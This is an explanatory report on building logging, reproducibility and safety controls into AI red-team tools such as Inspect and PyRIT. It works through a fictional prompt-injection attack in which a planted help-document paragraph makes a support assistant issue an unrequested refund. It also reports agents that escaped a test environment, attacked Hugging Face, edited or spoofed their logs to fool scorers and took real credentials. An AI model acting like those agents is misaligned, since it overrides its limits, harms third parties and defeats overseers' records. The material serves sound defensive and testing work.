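# Logging, reproducibility and safety controls in red-team tooling for AI systems

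## What red-team tooling is and what it means to build controls into it

Red-teaming is attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Red-team tooling is the software that carries out such attacks or helps people carry them out. Controls built into this software record what happened, make results repeatable and keep the test within the limits the owner agreed to.

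The term "red team" comes from the military. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US armed forces used it as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union, while a blue team played the United States. Computer security adopted the term with nearly the same meaning. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, so that the organisation learns what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

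"Red team" has a looser meaning for AI systems. Many people use "AI red team" for any group that tries to make a language model produce unwanted outputs, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Workshop participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet. Feffer and colleagues had looked at six public exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found that goals, team composition and reporting varied. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found.

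### From agreement to report

An engagement is one agreed exercise, with its own targets, period, rules and report. In cyber red-teaming, the testers and the target's owner first agree on written rules of engagement, which NIST's entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. The document also authorises the testers to carry out the activities it lists without asking for further permission. They need this because an organisation's policies usually forbid breaking into its systems.

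NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* says that testers and the organization being tested should agree on which systems are in scope and which are off limits, such as a payroll database too important to risk. They should also agree on who may test, at what hours and from which network addresses, and how testers must handle sensitive data. They should define what counts as an incident and who can let testing resume after one.

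The guide then divides the work into four phases:

- **Planning.** The two sides set goals and rules, and management signs them. Nobody tests anything yet.
- **Discovery.** Testers gather information about the target, scan it and compare what they find with lists of known vulnerabilities.
- **Attack.** Testers try to exploit a suspected weakness to confirm that it is real. Success often opens a view of further systems, which sends the team back to discovery.
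- **Reporting.** This phase runs alongside the other three. The rules of engagement come first, then logs and periodic reports, and at the end a report that rates the risks and recommends fixes.

Large engagements follow the same outline with more people and documentation. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the European Central Bank (ECB)'s procedure for attacking the live systems of financial institutions. Preparation takes up to six months. Active testing takes at least twelve weeks, during which the red team tries to reach agreed objectives, or "flags", while a small control team inside the institution keeps the exercise secret from the defenders. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. In the closure phase, attackers and defenders write separate reports and replay the attack together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks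 to undergo tests of this kind at least every three years, and the ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for them, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* by the law firm A&O Shearman (2025).

### The parts of a tool

Software for red-teaming AI systems has six main parts. The *target* is the model, application or network under test. The *attack generator* supplies hostile input, and can be a fixed list of prompts, a program that rewrites them, or a second language model that invents new ones. The *harness* feeds this input to the target, runs the tools that the target calls and collects the results. The *scorer*, which can be a rule, a person or another model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Storage* holds the run record, which is everything the software saves about one execution of the test: configuration, messages, tool calls, errors and scores. The *sandbox*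 is the isolated environment in which code or an agent runs.

Few teams get all six in one package. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* surveys 23 tools. Eighteen could run tests against a target, and the other five only assisted testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET distinguishes two designs among the 18. A benchmark-style tool such as Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, comes with a fixed set of attacks and may calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful. A harness-style tool such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the framework for running tests, and the user supplies the test data and much of the code.

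In PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for red-teaming generative AI, "converters" rewrite prompts, "attacks" steer the exchange and "memory" is the storage. According to Microsoft's documentation, prompts, targets, converters, attacks and scorers should all be swappable, so that a team can use an old attack on a new target. Teams can swap attacks and scorers, but every attempt still passes through the harness and ends up in storage, so a control placed in the harness or storage also applies to attacks written later.

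### One attempt, step by step

This report uses a fictional example throughout, in which a retailer runs a customer-support assistant. The assistant is a language model with two tools, one that searches the company's help documents and one that issues refunds. The retailer worries that somebody could slip text into a document to make the assistant pay out money. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means an attacker writes text that the model receives as data but treats as an instruction.

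The retailer and a red team agree on a two-week test. The testers get a copy of the assistant, ten invented customer accounts and a stand-in for the payment system that records refunds without moving money. They may alter one help document, the delivery guide. If anything reaches a real customer or the real payment system, testing stops.

1. The harness reads the configuration, which includes the model version, the assistant's standing instructions and the documents, and opens a run record.
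2. The attack generator writes a paragraph for the delivery guide. It states that company policy grants a full refund to everyone who asks about a late parcel, and that the assistant should issue it at once.
3. The harness places the altered guide in the sandbox, where the assistant's search tool can find it, and sends a harmless question from one of the invented customers: where is my parcel?
4. The assistant searches the documents and receives the altered guide. The model's next output is either an answer to the customer or a call to the refund tool.
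5. If it is a refund call, the harness passes it to the stand-in payment system and returns the result to the model. Each message and each call goes into the transcript, the part of the run record that lists them in order.
6. The scorer checks the stand-in's ledger. A refund that no customer asked for counts as a success for the attacker.

The attack generator can use that score to rewrite the paragraph and try again. The attacker in this example is whoever wrote the text in the guide, not the customer.

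### A written rule and a control in software

Under the ECB's framework, the red team should log all its actions for the replay with the defenders, as evidence for the report and for future reference. This written rule works only if every tester remembers it with every tool. If a tester opens a second window to try a quick idea and logs nothing, the gap may be discovered only weeks later, when the defenders try to match an alarm to an attack. A harness that will not start without a working log destination prevents one common form of this failure, which is using that harness without leaving a log.

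The idea of building controls into testing tools is older than AI red-teaming. NIST's 2008 guide advises test teams to keep a standard machine image preloaded with their tools, including some that automatically log testers' commands.

A team can likewise build reproducibility into its software instead of relying on a written checklist. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for people planning AI red-team exercises includes whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the activity. A team can answer yes in good faith and later find that nobody wrote down which version of the model it attacked. If the test harness copies the whole configuration into the run record before the first attempt, testers don't have to remember to record it.

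The rules in the refund test name ten accounts. As a safety control, the harness can load those accounts as a scope list, a machine-readable list of permitted systems and actions, and block refunds to any other account. Conventional red teams have similar controls. The ECB's framework mentions "scope and date kill switches", which disable the testers' software outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date.

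A control covers only the rules somebody has coded and the actions that pass through it. The log requirement doesn't cover the second window unless the sandbox blocks every other route to the target, and it cannot show that the log is complete. People also switch off controls that get in their way, sometimes with good reason. NIST's guide accepts that testers may have to disable security controls on their own machines because those controls block the scanning tools. It seems wiser to give a tool an explicit override, with its own log entry, than to assume that nobody will need one. Some rules are also hard to code. Stopping a test before it causes damage requires a judgement about what counts as damage, and in an unfamiliar system a person may have to make it.

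### Why AI systems make this harder

Conventional software usually behaves the same way each time, so a web page that fails to check a password today will fail to check it tomorrow. A language model usually draws each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so the same altered delivery guide and the same question can produce a polite answer on one attempt and a refund on the next. If the planted paragraph works one time in ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises cyber red teams to design engagements that capture this nondeterminism, for instance through randomised testing. Nondeterminism also makes a tester's note that "the attack worked" weaker evidence than it would be in a conventional test, and makes an exact record of the conditions more valuable.

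Agents, which are models that take actions through tools, add another difficulty. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, observes that agents' higher privileges and access to external tools give attackers more ways in and let an attack do more harm. Rules of engagement bind the people who have read and signed them, and NIST's guide calls it critical that every tester read and understand the plan. Nobody can require this of an agent in the same sense. A developer can paste the rules into the model's instructions, but the model may follow other text instead, which is the failure the refund test is designed to detect. This is the strongest reason for limits outside the model, and in 2026 agents under test did reach real systems.

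Red-team tooling can also produce a large amount of material. PyRIT's developers advertise assessments across hundreds of objectives. Three hundred objectives, with ten attempts each and five exchanges per attempt, would produce 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses. CSET's survey warns that logs of long automated runs can overwhelm the people who should act on them. Human review is also hard to scale. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges spent a whole weekend assessing the submitted reports by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*.

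Most toolmakers have turned to automated scoring. Over half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used an AI model as scorer, none explicitly provided for human scoring, and CSET found no discussion of the scorers' reliability in the documentation. So often nobody has checked the score or read the log behind it. Tools need to save every attempt, but people also have to be able to find the few that matter.

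### Where the recommendation comes from

In section 4.3 of a September 2025 position paper, Sinha and colleagues call for building these practices into the tools themselves. The paper, whose lead authors work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, argues more broadly that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. It recommends that AI red teams release their tools as open source or contribute to existing projects, make AI tools work with cyber tools so that teams with varying AI expertise can use them, and encode logging, reproducibility and safety controls within the tooling. The last recommendation takes up a single sentence, and the paper does not specify what a log should contain, which settings make a run repeatable or where a safety control should sit.

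The requests draw on a comparison with cyber red teams, which have long had Kali Linux, an operating system with a large collection of security tools, and Metasploit, a framework for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues judge that open AI red-team tools exist largely as research code, often without regular maintenance or the capacity for production-scale work. The tools also focus on the model and leave out much of the software around it.

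The paper connects this to a wider gap in practice, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, which is when rules of engagement are set. Without those rules, a harness has no scope list to load. However, published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private.

By late 2026, the "research code" criticism no longer fits the best-known tools. PyRIT had 117 contributors and reached version 0.11.0 in February 2026, according to the review site AppSec Santa. A second outside review, Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, dates version 1.0 to July 2026 and describes its architecture as stable. According to Microsoft's project page, the framework now saves conversations, scores and attack results to a database and has a graphical interface for human testers. The criticism was arguably too broad even in 2025, since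 Microsoft's own red team already used PyRIT in its operations. It may still apply to the many smaller tools. CSET's survey, which dates from August 2025 or later, found that many existing tools had no active developer to add new attacks.

The criticism that red-team tooling centres on the model has held up better. PyRIT can now attack whole products, including web applications and other network services, as well as models on their own. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* recommends it mainly for probing how the language-model components inside an agentic system respond to manipulation. In the refund test, probing only those components would leave much of the system unexamined. The assistant can write "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool, or call the tool and mention only the parcel. A scorer that reads only the replies would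 misjudge both cases. To score them correctly, the red-team tool must also observe the payment system. Somebody must also test the document store to learn how an attacker could alter the delivery guide, which is ordinary cyber red-team work.

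## What a tool should record about each run

The scorer in the refund test has to read the payment system's ledger as well as the assistant's replies. People who examine the test later need both, along with much that the testers knew at the time but didn't think to write down. The run record may be the only evidence left six months after the engagement, when an engineer might ask whether a new model has fixed the weakness or an auditor might ask who allowed the test.

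### The fields and the questions they answer

The table lists twelve fields, each with a question about the refund test that nobody could answer reliably without it.

| Field | Contents | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A unique code on every message, file and score | Two testers attacked the assistant on the same afternoon. Whose run produced this refund? |
| Operator and authorisation | Who started the run, and under which signed rules | Did this tester have permission to alter the delivery guide that day? |
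| Target and version | The assistant's build and the exact model behind it | Do customers now use the model that issued the refund? |
| Harness version | The test code and the packages it depends on | The success rate doubled in week two. Had the team updated its own software? |
| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives before the conversation | Had the retailer told the assistant to ignore instructions in documents? |
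| Sampling settings | Temperature, output limit, any random seed | Did the testers use the settings that customers get? |
| Messages and tool calls | Full content, in order, with times | Did the assistant read the altered guide before it issued the refund? |
| Network policy in force | The connections that the sandbox allowed | Could a refund have reached the real payment system? |
| Active safeguards | Filters, refund limits, approval policy | Did the model resist the planted text, or did a filter remove it first? |
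| Errors | Timeouts, refused requests, crashes, retries | Did the attack fail, or did the search tool? |
| Scorer version | The scoring rule, or the scoring model and its instructions | Would today's scorer have counted this attempt? |
| Score | The result and the reason for it | Which ledger entry made this attempt a success? |

Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely continuation. A seed, if the provider supports one, is a number that starts the random choices from the same point each time.

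A tool can copy most of these values from its configuration, but what the team configured may differ from what actually ran. Some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a newer release, so the record should hold both the name the harness requested and the version the provider returned. Similarly, a network policy file can list blocked addresses while a mistake elsewhere leaves them open, so the harness should try to reach a forbidden address before the first attempt and save the result.

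How a team counts errors can change the attack success rate. Suppose ten attempts produce one refund, six ordinary answers and three timeouts. The rate is 10% if the timeouts count as failed attacks and 14% if the team leaves them out. Either choice may be defensible, but if the tool records timeouts only as "no refund", later readers can't calculate the rate without them.

The scorer's version is probably the easiest field to forget. Microsoft's *Memory Labels and Advanced Memory Queries* shows why it matters with a small example. A model refused two harmful requests, saying each time that it could not assist. One scorer then searched the refusals for the word "molotov", another for "launder" and a third for "assist". The third, which Microsoft deliberately made bad, returned "true" for both refusals. The database then held six scores for the two refusals, two of them positive. Only the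 saved configuration of each scorer shows where the two positives came from.

### Inspect's log

Inspect, the harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every task it evaluates. Python code reads the log as an object called EvalLog, whose main parts UK AISI's *Log Files* describes:

- `status` and `error` show whether the run finished and, if it didn't, what stopped it.
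- `eval` holds the run's identity and configuration, including the task, the model and the creation time.
- `plan` lists the steps of the test and the settings for generating text.
- `samples` holds every test case with its input, output and score.
- `results` and `stats` hold the overall scores and the amount of text the model processed.
- `log_updates` lists later changes to the log's labels.

In Inspect, a "sample" is one test case and an "epoch" is one repetition of it, so ten attempts with the same altered guide would be one sample run for ten epochs.

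According to UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.log*, the configuration part includes a unique run identifier, the model's settings and address, the type of sandbox, the approval policy for tool calls, the scorers with their arguments, and a list of package versions. It also includes the commit (a code that identifies one saved state of the test software) and a flag for uncommitted changes. The flag matters because testers often edit an attack and run it before committing the change, so the recorded commit identifies code that differs from the code that ran.

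Testers also change settings during a run. If someone raises the time limit halfway through, Inspect keeps the original value and adds an entry recording the new value and who changed it, when and why. Each sample stores the time limit it ran under, so a reader can tell which attempts had more time.

The reference lists no dedicated fields for authorisation, network policy or the operator who launched the run. A team can record all three in Inspect's free-form tags and metadata, but a tester in a hurry can leave those blank. A short script that starts Inspect only after finding the operator's name and a reference to the signed rules would prevent that.

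Inspect writes a log even when an error stops the run or a tester interrupts it from the keyboard. A retry creates a new file and leaves the old one in place. This preserves evidence that teams might otherwise throw away, since an attack that crashes the target may itself be a finding. If the harness crashes before it can finish the log, a recovery function combines the samples already in the file with others from a temporary database. By default, it marks attempts that were still in progress as cancelled, and a retry runs them again. The tester can instead record them as terminated by the operator. The recovered log may then end with the run status "success" even if the attack failed, because the scores record the attack's outcome.

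Inspect keeps its own version of every message, but by default it saves the exact request to the provider and the exact response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. UK AISI reasons that these are enough to check that the harness sends and receives what it should, without using the space needed to store every call. This makes sense for a benchmark, but in red-teaming the important call can come at any point. If the refund happens on the seventh attempt, the log may hold only Inspect's version of the exchange. The `--log-model-api` option saves the raw request and response for every call, which seems worth the disk space for a two-week engagement with a small number of targets.

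People correct scores after a run, for instance when the scorer misread a ledger entry. Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and adds the new one with an author, a time and a reason. It also adds the edit to the sample's list of events and recalculates the totals. Changes to tags and metadata go into an append-only list. This history covers only edits made through Inspect's editing functions. UK AISI's examples show how to load a log, change it directly in Python and write it back, so the edit history can be trusted only if the file is otherwise protected against tampering.

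### PyRIT's memory

Munoz and Minnich (2024), with colleagues at Microsoft, introduced PyRIT as a framework that works with any model or platform. Their paper is useful as history, but the software has since changed. For example, Microsoft's current documentation describes a SQLite database that replaces an older DuckDB one.

The smallest unit in PyRIT's memory is the message piece, a single item of text, image or audio sent to or received from the target. According to Microsoft's description of the data types, each piece has an identifier, a conversation identifier, a position in the conversation, a role such as user or assistant, a time and an error status. The status can show that a response was blocked, which helps distinguish filtering from a refusal by the model.

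Each piece also holds both the original prompt and the converted prompt that PyRIT sent. In one of Microsoft's examples, a converter turns a plain English question about laundering money into Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. The database keeps the readable question, the encoded string and the name of the converter. Keeping the question makes it easier for a reviewer to search by topic, and keeping the encoded string lets them show what the target received. A tester can also retrieve the original questions later and send them through a different converter. According to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_models*, PyRIT's table of prompts can also store a digital fingerprint of each version, so a reader can check whether two stored texts are identical without comparing them word by word.

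A score is a separate entry, linked to the response being scored, with a written rationale and the identity of the scorer. An attack result summarizes the whole attempt. It contains the attacker's objective, the number of turns, the last response and an outcome, which can be success, failure or undetermined. The "undetermined" option is useful because without it, the tool would have to record an attempt with an unclear outcome as a success or a failure.

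PyRIT describes each target, scorer, converter and attack by its class and settings. From this description it calculates a hash, a short code that changes whenever the settings change. If one tester runs at temperature 0.7 and another at 0.8, the two targets get different hashes. The hashes help a team find runs with matching set-ups, which is a first step towards repeating one. In the guide for its own developers, Microsoft also asks them to include PyRIT's version number in each new type of database entry.

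PyRIT lets testers identify the operator by attaching labels to every prompt. The standard labels are "operator" and "operation". A team can set them once for all attacks from a machine, although labels in an individual script take precedence. The labels are free text that can name a tester and an engagement, but they do not establish that the tester had permission.

PyRIT can leave testers with less of a record than they expect. According to Microsoft's *Memory*, it can keep its database in the computer's working memory, on disk or in Microsoft's cloud. The working-memory option loses everything when the program ends, and most of Microsoft's example notebooks use it, so a tester who copies an example and changes only the target could end up with no record. PyRIT also omits, without warning, any message that a developer has flagged as not for storage, though it can still store a score for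 that message. The functions for correcting stored entries overwrite them and have no parameters for who made the change or why. If somebody changes an attack's outcome from "failure" to "success", the old value is gone unless the team has kept a copy. Inspect handles disputed scores better, but PyRIT records more fully how an attack prompt was produced.

### The record of one attempt

Below is a full record for the seventh of ten attempts on the support assistant. The values are as fictional as the retailer.

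| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 0137, attempt 7 |
| Operator and authorisation | Tester B; rules of engagement version 2, signed 2 March, valid 9 to 22 March |
| Target and version | Copy of the support assistant, build 5.2; requested and returned model versions match |
| Harness version | Commit a41f9c2, no unsaved changes; package list attached |
| System prompt | Full text attached, 412 words |
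| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed, at most 800 tokens (word fragments) per output |
| Network policy in force | Only the model provider and the stand-in payment system allowed; test connection to a blocked address failed at 10:02:11 |
| Active safeguards | Retailer's filter for hostile text on; refunds limited to the ten invented accounts |
| Errors | One request refused by the provider for exceeding its rate limit; second try worked |
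| Scorer version | Ledger check, version 3 |
| Score | Success: ledger entry 9 is a refund that no customer asked for |

The messages and tool calls form the transcript:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:13 | The harness places the altered delivery guide in the document store and saves both versions of the text. |
| 10:02:14 | The harness sends a question about a late parcel from invented customer 4. |
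| 10:02:15 | The assistant calls the search tool, which returns the altered guide. |
| 10:02:16 | The provider refuses the next model request. The harness waits and tries again. |
| 10:02:20 | The assistant calls the refund tool for customer 4, for 38 euros. |
| 10:02:20 | The stand-in payment system records the refund as ledger entry 9. |
| 10:02:22 | The assistant tells the customer that the parcel will arrive on Thursday. |
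| 10:02:23 | The scorer reads the ledger and counts a success. |

The retailer can act on the safeguards entry, which records that its filter was on when the attack worked. The filter may have missed the planted text because it checks what customers type, and the text came in through a document. Without that entry, the testers might recommend a filter that the retailer already has.

The recorded times show that the assistant read the altered guide five seconds before it issued the refund, but they don't prove that the guide caused the refund, since the assistant might sometimes refund late parcels anyway. To find out, the team needs to record attempts with the original guide in the same way.

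### Why long runs fill the disk

This attempt called the model only a few times. An agent that works on a task for an hour may call it hundreds of times, and the record can then grow much faster than the conversation.

Harnesses commonly send the whole conversation so far with each call, because many model interfaces keep no memory between calls. Suppose every turn adds one message. The first call carries one message, the second carries two and the hundredth carries 100. A log that saves each call in full stores

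1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050

copies, although the conversation contains only 100 different messages. At two kilobytes per message, that is about 10 megabytes instead of 0.2. In general, *n* turns produce *n*(*n* + 1)/2 copies, so ten times as many turns need about a hundred times the space. A run of 1,000 turns would store 500,500 copies.

The count is higher if each turn adds both an input and a reply. Call number *k* then carries 2*k* − 1 messages, and 100 calls carry 10,000 in total. Few teams would notice the duplication in a short attack. Under the simpler count, an attempt with five turns stores a total of 15 copies of its five messages.

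Inspect removes the repeats by storing each message once in a shared pool. Each model call's entry refers to messages by their position in the pool, so the first call refers to message 1, the second to messages 1 and 2, and so on. The references still accumulate, but each takes far less space than a message. UK AISI provides one function that condenses a list of events this way and another that restores it, so no text is lost. Inspect also stores images and other large blocks of content once, as attachments.

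Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has combined the removal of duplicate messages with zstd, a newer compression method. UK AISI states that the two changes together made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with much larger savings on longer tasks. It doesn't give separate figures, so removing duplicates may account for less than a tenfold saving on its own. A fiftyfold drop in the number of stored messages is also unlikely to make a file fifty times smaller, because older logs were probably already compressed, which removes some repetition, and logs contain a lot besides messages.

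PyRIT avoids most duplication by storing each piece of a conversation once, with its position, and assembling the conversation on request. It also stores the target's description once per conversation. However, when an attack branches, going back to an earlier point to try a different continuation, PyRIT copies the earlier messages under a new conversation identifier. According to Microsoft, each copy gets a new timestamp and keeps a link to the original prompt. A reader who sorts by time without following those links could wrongly conclude that the tester sent the same prompt twice.

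Inspect's references also show which messages the model received on each call. Some agents shorten their history when it becomes too long, so call 60 may leave out messages 5 to 40, and a plain list of messages would not show this. With the references, an investigator can check whether the altered guide was still in the model's input when it issued a refund.

### What the records miss

A harness can record only data that passes through it or that it retrieves from other systems. When the assistant calls the refund tool, the harness can log the request and the reply, but not what happens inside a real payment system afterwards, such as a second refund triggered by a retry or an email to the customer. The refund test avoids this gap by using a stand-in payment system whose ledger the scorer can read. With real systems, the team also has to collect their logs and match them to the run. A run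 identifier in every outgoing request makes this much easier, as would a trace format shared by all the systems.

Logs also miss much of what happens on the model provider's servers. A provider may run its own filters, add instructions or store part of the conversation, and the harness receives only the result, so two attempts with identical records can have run under different conditions. Inspect lists "model fallbacks", in which a different model replaced the one requested, and these could explain why one attempt in a series looks odd. PyRIT can record that a response was blocked, but neither entry includes the provider's reason.

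Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but some providers return only a summary or nothing. The record above shows no reasoning between the search result and the refund call. The assistant may have treated the planted paragraph as company policy, or misread the question as a complaint. If the provider doesn't return the reasoning, the harness can't save it, so the team has to test such explanations with further attempts, for example by removing the sentence about company policy.

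Agents add another gap because they have state that lasts beyond a single reply, such as saved memories, current permissions and unfinished tasks. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assessed how well PyRIT covers this state in a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community effort on AI security. The evaluators set up PyRIT in an isolated environment with GPT-4 as a target and compared PyRIT's functions with the two groups' earlier guide to red-teaming agents.

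The evaluators rated PyRIT's stored log as a complete audit trail but its tracking of agent state as unsupported. The ratings are compatible if the audit trail covers only the conversation. PyRIT could test what a model wrote about using a tool, but could not detect whether the agent used it. It could hold long conversations, but had no built-in way to detect gradual changes in behaviour, and it could not test several agents working together. In one of the evaluators' examples, an agent calls a financial system, and PyRIT would record the text of the reply but not the consequences of the call.

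Suppose the support assistant could also save notes about customers. On Monday, an attacker writes that customer 4 is entitled to a refund on every late parcel, and the assistant replies politely. On Tuesday, customer 4 asks about a parcel and gets a refund. Monday's transcript looks the same whether or not the assistant saved the note. To detect the change, the harness must read the assistant's saved notes before and after each conversation. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise concluded that testers need data from the agent's own software to check whether a false memory persists.

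The evaluation used an old model and the DuckDB storage that PyRIT has since replaced, so its details may not match the current version. It also rated PyRIT's support for validating whole agent systems at 40% without giving a basis for the figure. The main finding is more robust because it follows from PyRIT's position outside the agent, which a different database does not change. Microsoft's current list of key fields for a message still includes none for an agent's memory or permissions.

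Inspect records more when it runs the agent itself, because the tool calls then go through the harness and into the list of events. Each sample also includes a copy of the state Inspect held at the end. If the retailer instead gives the testers only a web address for a finished assistant, Inspect is also outside the agent and records little more than PyRIT does. The testers should then ask the retailer for the assistant's internal logs before the engagement begins, since the retailer may have to switch them on.

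## Storing, protecting and searching the logs

How far an auditor can rely on the refund test's log six months later depends mostly on how the team stored it. Many people could have opened the file by then, and someone may have corrected a score or removed a transcript with a real customer's name in it. The log may also be missing the last hour of a run because a disk filled up.

### Turning a log into evidence

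The sandbox is a bad place to keep the log because the agent under test works there too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the AI model and dataset platform. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that several agents realised they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers. Some tried, hoping to fool the automated scorer. These local copies were not the authoritative record, as the agents had worked out.

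A harness should send each entry to a separate machine as the event happens, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them (append-only storage). Each entry also needs a timestamp from a clock the agent can't alter, since investigators may have to match the entry with another organisation's logs.

Whoever administers the storage can usually still change the file. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character changes the code, and for a function such as SHA-256 nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same code. In a chain, each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash:

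h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

The starting value, h(0), can be the run identifier. The table shows a chain for three entries from the refund test, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column shows the hashes a checker would calculate if somebody later changed the refund from 38 euros to 3.

| i | Entry i | h(i) as saved | h(i) after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:15, the search tool returns the altered guide | 7c1e | 7c1e |
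| 2 | 10:02:20, the assistant refunds 38 euros to customer 4 | b94a | 5f03 |
| 3 | 10:02:23, the scorer counts a success | 20d7 | e8b1 |

The checker computes 5f03 for entry 2, but the log has b94a. A more careful forger would replace b94a as well, but then the saved hash of entry 3 would no longer match. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite every later hash, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. So the chain is only useful if somebody keeps the latest hash where the forger can't reach it. For example, the harness could send it to the retailer every evening. The checker also needs that copy to detect whether somebody has cut entries off the end, because a shortened chain is still consistent.

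A hash chain can't reveal that an event is missing if nobody logged it. If a tester works in a second window that isn't logged, the chain still passes verification. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents learned to replace part of the software that executes tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one of their trials, the transcript contains a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries unchanged. To expose them, a reader needs a second record that the agent can't influence, such as the log of the network gateway or of the target.

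Bugs in the harness can also falsify a log. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists a fix for one such bug, dated 25 October 2026. Before the fix, an agent that edited an earlier message could also alter the copy already in the log. A hash chain calculated over the finished file would not have revealed the edit, because it would have been computed from the altered message. The harness therefore has to hash a fixed copy of each entry when the event occurs.

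### What makes the logs hazardous

A red-team log records whatever a successful attacker obtains. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which a model took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anyone who can read the full transcripts of such runs may also be able to read the passwords, and possibly the personal details of people who don't know about the test.

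The attacks are also sensitive. The planted paragraph in the delivery guide works until the retailer fixes the assistant, and may keep working against other shops' assistants. Tests for dangerous technical knowledge produce even more sensitive logs. If an attack gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the log contains the explanation.

Other logs are distressing to read. Tests for violent or sexual content generate a lot of it, and although automated scoring reduces how much people see, they still have to read a sample to check that the scorer works. Microsoft's red team, drawing on its tests of 100 products, advises letting testers step away when they need to and supporting their mental health. Software can show the category first, hide text and images until the reviewer asks for them, and blur the images. It can also limit how many such items one person sees in a day and let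 reviewers decline a category.

### Redaction, access and deletion

The easiest way to protect credentials is to issue them only for the engagement and revoke them afterwards, so that any left in the log no longer work. For other sensitive data, a tool can search the log for text that looks like keys, names or card numbers and replace it. Pattern searches miss anything an agent has encoded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face split and encrypted many of their commands, so a search for passwords would have missed any in those commands.

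Redaction can also remove evidence that an investigation needs. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July 2026 to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that it had found while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were looking at the same incident. If OpenAI's tools had permanently redacted every credential, it would have had no credentials to ask about. It seems better to keep a sealed original and let most people work from a redacted copy, in which a consistent label such as "key 14" replaces each secret, so that readers can still see when two runs used the same secret.

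Removing a name from a log entry breaks a hash chain built from whole entries. The harness can avoid this by hashing each sensitive field separately and building the chain from those hashes. Someone can then delete the name but keep its hash, and the chain still verifies. Names and phone numbers are easy to guess, so an outsider could hash a list of candidates until one matched. To prevent this, the harness adds a random value to each field before hashing it, and deletes that value along with the name.

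Access can follow the same division. In the refund test, the retailer's managers might see the findings and the success rate, while the testers and engineers see the redacted transcripts. Only two named people would see the originals, and the system would log each time one of them opened a file. A wider group can see the planted paragraph once the retailer has fixed the assistant. Material such as the nerve-agent answer should probably stay with the smallest group permanently.

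The hardest choice is when to delete logs. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and deleted logs can't be stolen. But faults in test environments can stay hidden for months. In a search that began on 23 July 2026, the earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, those from before 24 April would have been gone when the search began. In August it found another incident, from January.

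A team can set different retention periods for different parts of the record. It might keep versions, settings and hashes for several years, transcripts for one year, and personal data only until the report is final, and stop all deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Even so, an investigation that starts after the transcripts are deleted has less to work with. From settings alone, Anthropic might have been able to list the runs in a faulty environment, but it could hardly have learned what the models did there.

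### Logs as untrusted input

Software that opens a log may act on what it finds there. An Inspect log names the scorer that a run used, and the name can point to a Python file. Inspect's rescoring command used to import such a file, which runs the code in it. A reviewer who rescored someone else's log could therefore have run that person's code, provided the file was also on the reviewer's machine, perhaps in a folder they shared. Version 0.3.287 of Inspect, dated 31 October 2026, stopped the command from importing such files and made it print what it loads from the log. Three days earlier, UK AISI had made a similar change for recalculating, editing and recovering logs, and marked it as one that could break existing set-ups.

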